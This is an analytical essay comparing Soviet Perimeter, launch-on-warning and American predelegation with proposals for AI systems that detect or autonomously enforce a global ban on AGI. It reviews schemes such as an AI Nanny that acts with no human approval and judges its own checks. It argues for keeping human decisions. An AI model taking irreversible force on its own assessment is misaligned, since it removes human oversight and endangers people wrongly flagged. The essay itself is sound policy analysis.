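# Lessons from automated nuclear retaliation and launch on warning for autonomous AI enforcement of a ban on AGI

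## Automatic nuclear retaliation and AI enforcement of a ban on AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some researchers want governments to ban its development everywhere. Enforcing such a ban requires detecting violations and stopping them, and AI could do either. A detection-only monitor is an AI system that reports suspected violations to people, who decide what to do. Under autonomous enforcement, the AI system also acts on what it detects, for instance by cutting the power to a data centre, without a human approving that particular action.

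The nuclear powers faced a version of this choice during the Cold War. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so the United States and the Soviet Union built networks of sensors and computers to warn of an attack, and made plans to fire back quickly. The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, a system meant to transmit the order to retaliate even after an attack had killed the leadership. Nuclear command is the closest historical case of preparing to use irreversible force quickly in response to warnings processed by machines, and those warning systems produced several false alarms.

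### Why some people want a worldwide ban

One of the most detailed drafts of a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of extinction from advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) worry most about artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. An AI's behaviour comes from training, and nobody can reliably predict from its billions of numerical weights what it will do in a new situation. So training could produce a system that was much smarter than people and had the wrong goals, and they argue that humanity would then get no second attempt. AGI matters to them mainly as a step towards ASI. The draft aims to stop development before AI can automate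 AI research, because they think superintelligence might follow within months or a few years.

The number of experts who share the worry depends on the threshold chosen. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at the leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task. The majority put the chance lower. The MIRI team replies that governments regulate nuclear plants to guard against far smaller risks.

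The ban has to be global because a partial one would only change who builds AGI first. The MIRI team estimates that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries alone would gain perhaps a couple of years. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which criticizes a voluntary pause, argues that militaries want exactly the hazardous capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and that a treaty would be ineffective without verification and the threat of force. Supporters and critics of a ban therefore agree that it would need someone able to check compliance and someone able to stop violators.

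### Who would decide to use force

Of the main proposals, only the oldest plainly hands that decision to a machine. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) imagines an AGI somewhat smarter than people, with access to worldwide surveillance, command of a large force of robots, and links to robot factories, buildings and self-driving cars. Its purpose would be to delay the "Singularity", the runaway technological change that superhuman AI might set off, until people had worked out how to make it go well. One of its built-in goals is to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals, which would include a rival AGI. After 200 years it would have to hand control to a more intelligent successor.

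No person approves the machine's actions in this scheme. The closest things to checks are a "strong inhibition" against actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them beforehand, and an instruction to stay open to suggestions that the machine has misread its goals. The machine applies both itself. It estimates what the majority would think, without a vote, and judges whether a complaint has merit. Goertzel acknowledges that the machine might misinterpret the goal that tells it to consider whether it is misinterpreting its goals, and he calls this a tough problem without a perfect solution.

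He accepts the risk because he expects people to become steadily worse at spotting and preventing disasters. Regulators are slow, he argues, while technology lets smaller and less capable groups do more damage each year. In a later journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also allows for a nanny that would block the Singularity forever.

Alexey Turchin, a writer on global catastrophic risks, proposes in *Narrow AI Nanny* to replace a superintelligent nanny, which would bring back the control problem it was supposed to solve, with narrow AI systems that excel at particular tasks, especially sifting surveillance data. In his scenario, the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower uses these systems to gain a decisive advantage and take over the world. It then sets up a global "AI Police" to find the people and companies doing forbidden AI research.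 The police would have instruments in every research centre capable of such work, and would try to predict violations as well as catch them.

The plan does not specify who would authorise the use of force. A state owns the system, which suggests that officials would be involved, but there is no step at which a named person reviews an accusation. Turchin says that he does not recommend the plan, calls its implementation potentially dangerous and immoral, and warns that a state which overestimated its advantage could start a world war. However, he ends by suggesting that the approach could be humanity's only chance.

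The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers enforcement as part of a more general concern, his vulnerable world hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, some future technology, AI or another, may make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes far better at controlling how people and states use it. One remedy he discusses is preventive policing, the capacity to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. He illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, at a cost of perhaps $140 per person per year. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes suspicious footage to a monitoring station, where a human officer looks and listens, then chooses whether to question the wearer or to send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. No state has attempted mass surveillance on this scale, but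 the enforcement design is fairly conservative because a person decides how to respond. Bostrom does not say whether the world should build it.

The MIRI draft keeps people in charge at almost every stage. It would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP, a count of the arithmetic in training), less than the roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Most of the checking would rely on inspectors, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers, with tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips themselves to follow later. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy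 and sanctions, and Scher and colleagues leave member states free to escalate to other means of disrupting a project.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that signatory nations may have to use military force to enforce a ban. It cites the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as precedent. Governments would decide whether to use force, and the supplement says they should make the threat unmistakable in advance so that nobody miscalculates.

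*Superintelligence Strategy* also leaves the decision to use force to states, but each would decide for itself, without a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that bids for AI dominance can expect rivals to sabotage its project. The possible measures escalate from espionage to covert tampering with training runs, open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and, finally, wider hostilities. A project can be attacked if any one rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk. That is a low bar for the use of force, and a mistaken belief would meet it as easily as a correct one.

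The same strategy includes something very close to a detection-only monitor. An AI inspector inside a data centre would examine code and commands, then issue either a report that protects confidential information or a bare verdict of compliance or non-compliance. This secrecy is attractive because a human inspector might learn or leak too much. But an official who receives only a verdict of "non-compliant", without the evidence, has very little with which to test it. Although people would still formally make the decision, the machine's assessment would largely determine it.

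### The same five steps in nuclear command and in a ban

Splitting any such system into sensing, assessment, decision, execution and recall makes cases easier to compare, though neither field officially uses this division.

| Step | Nuclear command | Enforcement of an AGI ban |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites pick up the heat of rocket engines, and radars track objects in flight | Inspectors, chip monitors and intelligence agencies look for large training runs |
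| Assessment | Officers at a warning centre judge whether the signals mean an attack | A person or a program judges whether a run breaks the rules |
| Decision | A head of state, or someone with delegated authority, orders a launch or waits | A council, a government or the AI system chooses whether to act |
| Execution | Crews authenticate the order and fire | An operator or a program cuts power, disables chips or attacks the site |
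| Recall | Bombers can turn back; a ballistic missile in flight cannot | Power can come back on; a bombed data centre stays bombed |

A detection-only monitor automates sensing and perhaps assessment, while autonomous enforcement also automates the decision. Most arguments about "a human in the loop" are about which of these steps the human handles, and a person who handles one step may have no power over the next.

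Assessment deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a rule can settle a case before anyone has thought about it. Under the definitions in the MIRI draft, the parties would assume that any unauthorised AI development beyond the limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. This assumption has a good rationale, since intent is hard to prove and a violator would lie about it. But the parties would then be inferring purpose from a measurement of computing power, so a wrong measurement would lead to a wrong finding about purpose.

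A false positive is an alarm when there is no violation or attack, such as when the monitor flags a weather-forecasting supercomputer as a forbidden training run. A false negative is a missed violation or attack, such as when a company splits a forbidden run across many small sites and the monitor doesn't detect it. Making a given detector more sensitive usually reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

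The proposals give strong priority to avoiding false negatives. Scher and colleagues write that nobody anywhere can be allowed to develop superintelligence even once, and they compare the danger of a single such system to a mass thermonuclear exchange. Bostrom guesses that, after a few major cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. These positions are reasonable if one accepts their premises, but they imply a great many false alarms. With autonomous enforcement, every false alarm that gets past assessment leads to an attack on somebody innocent.

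Missed violations would probably also become more likely over time. The computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued, a training run that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would need less than 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, which would put it below the MIRI draft's threshold for monitoring. The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods as well as chips.

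The base rate is the proportion of monitored sites that are actually violating the ban, for example two in 10,000 data centres training forbidden models. When violations are that rare, even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms, because nearly all the sites it checks are innocent.

A veto lets a person stop an action that the system would otherwise take. Suppose a program will cut a data centre's power in ten minutes unless a duty officer presses a button. This is a weaker check than requiring the officer's approval. If the officer is asleep or can't make sense of the screen in time, the power goes off under a veto rule but stays on under an approval rule. The MIRI draft uses both rules. Proactive decisions by its Executive Council, which at first would consist of the United States and China, need consensus, so the council can't act if the two disagree. Decisions by the draft's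 technical body stand unless either council member vetoes them. The draft also lets the council delegate authority to the technical body, and the more it delegates, the more the arrangement depends on a member using its veto in time.

The pressure to automate enforcement would come from a shortage of time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that, because their draft agreement leaves AI chips in existence, a country that decided to defy it might build ASI quickly and leave others little time to intervene. They are optimistic that strong verification and political will can handle this problem. Someone less optimistic could use the same worry to argue for removing the human decision, much as people have cited short missile flight times to argue for deciding faster about retaliation.

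### Nuclear history in arguments about automated force

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) makes the best-developed argument from nuclear history against automated force, at least within writing on catastrophic AI risk. It first argues that AI makes combat faster and harder for people to follow, which puts pressure on commanders to hand more decisions to AI. As evidence that governments would hand over such decisions, it cites MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency programme that a leak exposed in 2014. MonsterMind was meant to detect and block cyberattacks autonomously, and the reporting suggested that it might one day strike back with no human involvement.

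If several states retaliate automatically, one error can set off a chain of attacks and counter-attacks before anyone intervenes. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "flash war", after the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another wiped about a trillion dollars off share values in minutes. Markets recovered quickly, but Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that the world would do so after a flash war. A flash war requires automated systems on at least two sides, so the argument applies less directly to a single enforcement AI that shuts down a laboratory, unless the laboratory's government has automated its own response.

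Their historical case is the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, when the duty officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false. They hold that protocol called for a counterstrike, that one would probably have followed if he had passed the warning on, and that an AI in his place could have triggered a nuclear war. Their argument depends heavily on the claim that a counterstrike was likely. Even in their account, Petrov had superiors and his role was to assess the warning, so he caught a sensor error rather than overruling an order to fire. The case supports keeping a person who can doubt the sensors, but it is harder to establish whether a launch would have followed without him.

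The 2023 overview also tells the story of Vasili Arkhipov. In October 1962, American warships were dropping depth charges to force a Soviet submarine near Cuba to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, was out of radio contact, and had grown so hot inside that men were fainting. Firing required the consent of the captain and the political officer, and in this account both gave it. Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be aboard and talked the captain out of it. No machine had raised the alarm, and two of the three people whose judgement mattered were ready to fire. The episode is therefore evidence for including an additional person with the standing to refuse, but only weak evidence that people in general are the safe part of the system. Neither story shows whether people or machines get such judgements wrong more often.

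Writers on AGI bans and AI sabotage have mostly drawn on other parts of nuclear history. The MIRI draft borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections, as does an earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which also draws on the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Superintelligence Strategy* models its approach on deterrence and borrows particular practices, such as siting likely targets away from cities. It warns that one side might misread an act of sabotage, and recommends agreed escalation ladders as a remedy. But deterrence works by influencing people who are choosing whether to act, so it does nothing about false warnings. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary whom Hendrycks and colleagues quote in the 2023 overview, called deterrence "a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents".

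Very little published work seems to apply the record of nuclear warning systems directly to policing an AGI ban. The 2023 overview uses that record to argue against automated retaliation between states. Extending the argument to an AI system with the power to shut down a suspected violator requires a further inference, which was outside the overview's scope.

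## Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership is lost

A country that deters nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate needs someone left to give the order. A decapitation strike, meant to kill the leaders or cut their communications, could leave a country with hundreds of working missiles and nobody able to fire them. The Soviet Union had particular reason to worry about this because very few people could make the decision to launch. Its solution was Perimeter, which entered service in 1985, according to an article by the journalist David Hoffman about one of its engineers (West Hawaii Today, 2012).

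The evidence suggests that Perimeter automated nearly everything except the final decision. It later became famous as the "Dead Hand", supposedly a fully automatic machine that would destroy the United States after everyone in Moscow had died. Public evidence about the system is limited, and some of the best-known accounts depend on the same man.

### From the first alarm to the launch

In peacetime, Soviet launch systems were physically unable to carry out a launch order. Podvig (2025), a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the leadership first had to issue a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order. If the warning system raised an alarm, the duty officer at the General Staff, the top military headquarters, would set up a conference call, which probably had to include the General Secretary,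 the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send the preliminary command from their portable terminals. Because this command did not launch anything, Podvig thinks the threshold for issuing it was not prohibitively high.

The preliminary command also authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch without further instructions if it established that the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone and received confirmation of nuclear explosions. Beudot, drawing on Hoffman's history of the arms race, writes in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* that the detectors measured seismic shocks, light, radioactivity and air pressure.

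Requiring all the conditions at once guarded against errors that could satisfy one of them alone. A severed cable could cut off the leadership but would not produce a flash or radioactivity. If a Soviet warhead exploded by accident, the detectors would register it, but the leaders would probably still be reachable. The conditions were not completely independent, since a large earthquake could both shake the seismic detectors and break the cables, which is a good reason to measure light and radioactivity as well.

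If the post ordered a launch, command rockets would fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the order and the codes that unlocked the weapons, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited. Missiles in silos could then fire without any action by the local crews. Submarines and bombers could probably pick up the signal too.

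The command rockets provided a way around cut cables, dead crews and crews who hesitated. Beudot, citing Hoffman's book, reports that many officers who received a launch order during earlier exercises tried to call headquarters to check it. A planner would see these calls as a dangerous delay, but they were also an informal safeguard. Perimeter removed this safeguard because its orders would go straight to the missiles, leaving nobody at the silos able to question them.

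### The test of 13 November 1984

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart in what looked like a routine test. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, explained that the first missile had transmitted the launch order to the second. His sources were Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials corroborated key details.

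The General Staff began the exercise from a simulated war room in Leningrad. It sent a radio station in the Moscow military district a message containing part of the codes that normally prevented lower ranks from launching, which enabled the station to issue a launch order by itself. The station then sent the order to an SS-20 missile serving as the command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The SS-20 flew to within radio range of SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order from space. One SS-18 left its silo and flew towards a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

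In a real war, according to Blair, after the station was activated, electronic devices would first register that the General Staff had gone silent and that nuclear weapons had exploded nearby. The equipment would then compose the launch order, and a buried antenna would transmit it to command rockets up to 600 miles away.

The test is strong evidence that the relay worked, since American intelligence saw both missiles fly, but much weaker evidence about who made the decision. No nuclear weapons had gone off near Moscow, so the organisers must have simulated that condition or skipped it, and Blair does not report whether anyone at the station had a choice about sending the order.

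### How much of the decision was automatic

Blair describes a system that was totally automated except for "certain mechanical procedures", which a small team had to be present to carry out. Hoffman calls Perimeter "partially automatic" and describes a handful of duty officers, in deeply buried spherical bunkers, who might have had to decide whether to retaliate. He wrote about Valery Yarynich, an engineer and colonel whose job from 1984 was to get the troubled system working. Yarynich saw these officers as a last chance for somebody to say no, and thought they might see no point in firing if half the world was already gone. According to Beudot, Hoffman was less confident and expected a well-drilled crew to push the button once the checklist was complete.

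The automated version and the version with officers in charge both owe a good deal to one informant, since Hoffman reports that Yarynich gave Blair key details about Perimeter in the early 1990s. The two accounts are also closer than they look, because a small team following a fixed procedure could fit either description. Whether such a team really decides anything depends on its orders and training, which are not public.

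The word "automatic" has caused some of the confusion. When readers questioned *Dr. Strangelove Meets Reality*, his 2006 post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, Podvig replied that Blair had mixed different parts of the problem. Missiles could launch without their local crews, he said, but this had very little to do with whether a machine would decide to retaliate. Perimeter clearly automated much of the sensing and nearly all of the execution, and the dispute is about whether it also automated the decision.

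The original plan did automate the launch. According to the chapter in Podvig's book, the leader would have switched Perimeter on at the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would have launched automatically unless its command station received an order to stop within a set time. The leaders could veto the launch only if their order got through, but Perimeter was meant for situations in which communications had failed. A false alarm combined with a broken link could therefore have started a war that the leaders were trying to call off. The planners recognised that they might be unable to stop the process, and by all indications they never deployed Perimeter in this form. Instead, the command rockets launch only if a person orders it.

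Podvig's best evidence is an internal Communist Party document from 1985. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's military industry department, complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. The top command would have activated this system in a crisis, after notifying the adversary. Belyakov would hardly have written this if Perimeter, which entered service the same year, already worked that way. Podvig concludes that the idea lacked support in the leadership and that the Soviet system never worked this way, so someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation.

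This is the most convincing reading, partly because it rests on a document from the time and not only on later recollections. But Podvig says that nobody outside knows how much autonomy the operators of the reserve post had. "Human in the loop" would describe both an officer with real discretion and one with orders to launch as soon as three lights come on.

Even less is known about Perimeter today. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on "combat duty", and a former commander said in 2018 that it had been improved, according to *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* (Reader Supported News). Neither remark indicates whether the improvements changed the human role. Podvig warns that current Russian procedures may differ from the Soviet ones.

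### A system meant to restrain Soviet leaders

According to a passage in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, another of the designers, later told *Wired* magazine that Perimeter was meant to keep an overeager Soviet leader from launching too early in a crisis. Zheleznyakov spoke of cooling down the "hotheads".

Perimeter's logic is sound because the system makes it safer to wait. A leader who receives a doubtful warning can fire at once, and perhaps start a nuclear war by mistake, or wait, and perhaps lose the ability to retaliate. Suppose the warning has a 10 per cent chance of being genuine, and a genuine attack would have a 50 per cent chance of preventing any retaliation. Waiting then carries a 5 per cent risk that an attack goes unanswered. If Perimeter reduced the 50 per cent chance to 10 per cent, the risk from waiting would fall to 1 per cent, while firing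 at once would still carry a 90 per cent chance of attacking a country that had done nothing. An anxious leader can also issue the preliminary command instead of launching, and the reserve post cannot gain the authority to fire unless bombs go off.

The system's secrecy is harder to explain. A threat of certain retaliation can deter only an enemy who knows about it, and Yarynich told Hoffman that keeping Perimeter secret was "utter stupidity". The Soviet Union never announced the system, and the American public learned of it from Blair's article in 1993, after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist.

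This problem weakens the claim about restraint less than it would weaken a claim about deterrence, because only Soviet leaders had to know that they could wait. But secrecy still carried a risk, since an American planner who had never heard of Perimeter might have believed that a decapitation strike could succeed. Podvig notes that the Soviet Union did not try to explain even the basic principles of its nuclear command to the United States, and he doubts that Washington would have believed the explanation. Belyakov's wish to notify the adversary suggests that at least one senior official saw the problem with secrecy.

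One Soviet document gives the designers' account some independent support. It suggests that the military expected only about 15 per cent of its mobile missile launchers to survive an attack, and thought that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Retaliating with so few launchers would depend heavily on getting the order through, which was Perimeter's job. However, the same plans imply that Soviet leaders already felt less pressure to fire early than the designers' account suggests. It is unknown how far Perimeter calmed anyone during an actual alarm, and the claim that it was built to do so comes from two men who had reason to present their work favourably.

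### American commanders with authority to retaliate

The United States dealt with the same danger mainly through predelegation, which gives subordinates authority in advance to act under stated conditions. Blair writes that American commanders could order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national authorities and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, which are almost the same conditions as Perimeter's. He dates such arrangements from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s, and in 1993 he presumed they were still in effect.

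Blair called this America's own version of the doomsday machine, with less gadgetry and more people holding the authority to launch. The conditions are comparable, but the two arrangements carry different risks. A commander can ask questions, notice that a report makes no sense, or decide that one explosion is probably an accident. A commander can also misjudge the situation or act on personal convictions, and that danger grows with the number of people who hold the authority. Perimeter concentrated the decision in one or a few posts and took the missile crews out of it. Blair mentions no American equivalent of the preliminary command, which kept the Soviet authority switched off until the leaders had reason to fear an attack.

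Predelegation lets a state prepare for the loss of its leaders without giving the launch decision to a machine. But leaving the decision to a human does not ensure that an elected government controls it. Blair wanted the United States to revoke any authority that allowed a launch without the explicit permission of civilian leaders.

### Whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable

A state might also automate its nuclear weapons to frighten its opponents. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other must swerve to avoid a crash. A leader who threatens nuclear war might well back down, because carrying out the threat could be suicidal, but a computer would not back down for that reason unless somebody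 programmed it to.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces but left the consequences vague. They then read a version with an explicit threat to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one form, Putin controlled the decision, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Both included confirmation of the order by British and American intelligence.

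The first sample was 800 members of the public in September 2023, about half of whom saw each form of the threat. The second was about 1,060 members of the public in February 2024. For this group the researchers removed a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, because it might have exaggerated the difference. The third was 117 Members of Parliament in October 2024, who also didn't see that sentence and read both forms in random order.

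Making the threat explicit had a clear effect. In the first study, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning rose from 35 to 56 per cent, and support for using missiles and aircraft fell from 54 to 45 per cent. The additional effect of automation varied between the samples:

| Automated threat compared with one under Putin's control | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
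|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference (0.56 points) |
| Willingness to defy it | Lower; strong opposition to defying it was 20%, against 10.9% | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 percentage points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference (1.61 points) |

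Oddly, the MPs were less willing to defy the machine, even though they put the chance of a Russian launch at about 39 per cent in both cases. The difference in willingness was only 0.18 on a seven-point scale. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for an unfamiliar system that nobody could bargain with, or may have found it easier to justify backing down to voters. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

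There is suggestive evidence that automation makes people more likely to give in, but no good evidence that it makes legislators believe a launch is more likely. The respondents also knew that the automated system was switched on. A real government would have to convince its rival of this, and it is easy to lie about a computer setting. We can learn little about Perimeter from the experiments, because Perimeter was secret and waited for nuclear explosions, whereas the imaginary Russian system would have fired first in response to conventional weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend building such a system, and they worry that the possible advantage in coercion could tempt states to build one.

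### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that new weapons were leaving the president too little time to respond. A ballistic missile from a submarine takes about 15 minutes to arrive, and a hypersonic cruise missile might take six. They considered building forces that could absorb a first strike, attacking first if intelligence showed that a strike was imminent, and stationing missiles close to adversaries to push them into negotiating. Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose a response the president had already approved, and direct forces to carry it out.

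The American system shares Perimeter's nickname but would do nearly the opposite job. Perimeter let leaders delay retaliation until bombs had exploded, when there was little doubt about the attack. The American system would act on sensor data while the weapons were still on their way, and would choose the response based on its own assessment of them. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge that it would go far beyond a dead man's switch.

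Five years later, they revised the idea in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. A new president would work through possible attacks in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would show the president the choice that best fitted the attack under way. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the chosen response itself. The president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and inform the adversary. This is very close to the proposal that Belyakov thought the Soviet leadership had neglected.

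Lowther and McGiffin say that this avoids giving AI decision-making authority. That is hard to accept, because in automatic mode a program would decide both that an attack was happening and which scenario it resembled. Their safeguard is to require several algorithms of different designs to agree, and to bring in a person if they don't. This should catch a flaw that only one algorithm has, but if all of them received the same false data, they could make the same mistake and no person would be brought in.

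In *Whither Skynet?*, the weapons analyst O'Brien (2019) criticized the original proposal, arguing first that the threat was much less new than it appeared. On a long flight, Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives leaders more time. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo cannot reach an air base in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington have been a real danger for decades, but American missile submarines at sea would survive to retaliate.

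His objection to the machine itself is that its data would be unreliable. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. O'Brien pointed out that there is never any doubt about where the stones are on a Go board. Before a war, an adversary would try to feed false information to American sensors, and once fighting began it would destroy many of them. People find it hard to judge events in those conditions, and he saw no sign that a computer would do better. A system tolerant enough to ignore strange or missing data might also fail to respond to a real attack.

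O'Brien preferred simpler ways to gain time, such as mobile command posts, sealed instructions aboard submarines, and restoring mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft. These seem to me the right engineering priorities, and they are closer to Perimeter's original purpose than the American proposal is.

Schwartz and Horowitz find that nearly all scholars who are relatively optimistic about AI in nuclear command still see substantial risk in removing people from decisions to use nuclear weapons. China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have made policy commitments to limit AI and automation in this area.

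### Conditional authority for an enforcement system

Podvig and Blair wrote about missiles, so any lesson for AI enforcement is an inference from their work. The preliminary command is probably the most useful part of the design to copy. In ordinary times, an enforcement system would have no technical means to cut a data centre's power. A council of governments could give it that ability during an emergency, for a limited period, and only against sites where chip monitors, electricity readings and inspectors all pointed to a forbidden training run. These sources can fail separately, unlike three programs that read the same chip data. If the council then became unreachable, an official at a backup site would decide whether to act.

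Such conditions make enforcement easier to evade, because a violator only has to suppress one of the three required kinds of evidence. Limiting the authority to a crisis helps less than it might seem to, because officials are more likely to believe a false alarm when they already expect trouble. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch by Perimeter clearly rose in a nuclear crisis. Perimeter could wait for nuclear explosions, which are very hard to mistake for anything else. By contrast, a ban on AGI is supposed to work before anyone has built AGI, so its enforcers would have to act on less conclusive evidence.

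The Soviet Union had an unusually strong reason to automate the decision to retaliate, because it was planning for the possibility that everyone authorized to make it would be dead. Hoffman and Podvig report that it still left the final decision to a person. The officials enforcing a ban on AGI would usually be alive and reachable, so anyone who wants to skip their approval has to show that asking for it would take too long.

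## Launch on warning and the minutes it leaves for a decision

A country that launches on warning fires its missiles because sensors report an attack, before any warhead has exploded. It can instead ride out the attack and retaliate with the forces that survive. A third term, launch under attack, causes confusion because the two sides in the Cold War used it differently. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff gave it the same definition as launch on warning, a launch between the detection of an attack and the arrival of the first warhead, according to a collection of declassified records from the National Security Archive (2019). Soviet planners meant a launch after the first warheads had exploded, while others were still in flight.

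Launch on warning is probably the best-known case in which there seems to be no time to consult anyone. Missile flight times alone did not set the deadline for a decision, since the United States and the Soviet Union faced similar missiles and planned for them differently.

### The timeline of an attack

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out the American procedure minute by minute for an attack by Russian land-based missiles. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in about 15 minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. The last column of the table applies Blair's pace to that shorter flight, assuming that nobody hurries or skips a step.

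| Step | Land-based missiles (minutes after launch) | Submarine missiles, at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1: satellites pick up the hot exhaust | 1 |
| Assessment | 4: warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat | 4 |
| Conference | 4–10: staff reach the president and advisers, and a commander explains the options | 4–10 |
| Decision | 10–17: the president deliberates | No time, because the order is due at minute 10 |
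| Transmission | 17–20: the president proves his or her identity and the Pentagon sends the order | 10–13 |
| Launch | 20–27: crews check the order and unlock the missiles, which leave from minute 22 | First missiles leave at minute 15 |
| Impact | 27–30 | About 15 |

In the land-based case, the head of Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, has about a minute to explain the options and how many Russian civilians each would kill. The president then has about seven minutes to decide. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs and about ten other senior people should be on the call, but Blair writes that they sometimes fail to connect in time, and that those who do only listen unless the president asks for their views. None of them has a vote. The launch order is half the length of a tweet, and nobody can cancel it once the missiles have been launched.

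Estimates of the president's time to decide vary. Blair had earlier put it at 10 minutes at most, The Japan Times (2017) reported. The arms-control scholar Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three minutes at best, after subtracting the time needed to establish that the attack is real and to launch the missiles. The estimates may differ partly because of whether the president waits for ground radars to confirm the attack. In Blair's timeline, that confirmation comes between minute 10 and minute 15, so a president who waited for it could have as little as two minutes left.

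Even the time needed for the mechanical steps is disputed. Analysts at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas once calculated that launch crews needed 11 minutes to receive, check and carry out an order. Blair, who was a launch officer in the early 1970s, told the National Security Archive that it took at most three minutes, though the longer figure might have been right for the late 1960s. The difference of at least eight minutes is longer than all the time Blair allots to the president.

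The submarine case is worse than the table suggests, because the first targets might be the people and radio links needed to give the order. A 1981 Pentagon study examined a scenario in which attacks on the command system began 3.5 minutes after the first submarine missile broke the surface. It concluded that no combination of equipment and procedures would make it possible to assess the attack, decide on a response and transmit the order in that time. The silos might survive longer, since Soviet submarine missiles of the 1970s were too inaccurate to threaten them. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because of the same danger to its own command system.

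### Confirmation by two kinds of sensor

American warning officers treat an attack as a viable threat only after two independent sources that work on different physical principles have reported it. This rule is called "dual phenomenology". Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine, which burns for the first four to seven minutes of flight. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain later bounce radio waves off the incoming objects. A heat source on the ground might resemble a launch in the satellite data, but the radars would have nothing to track across the Arctic.

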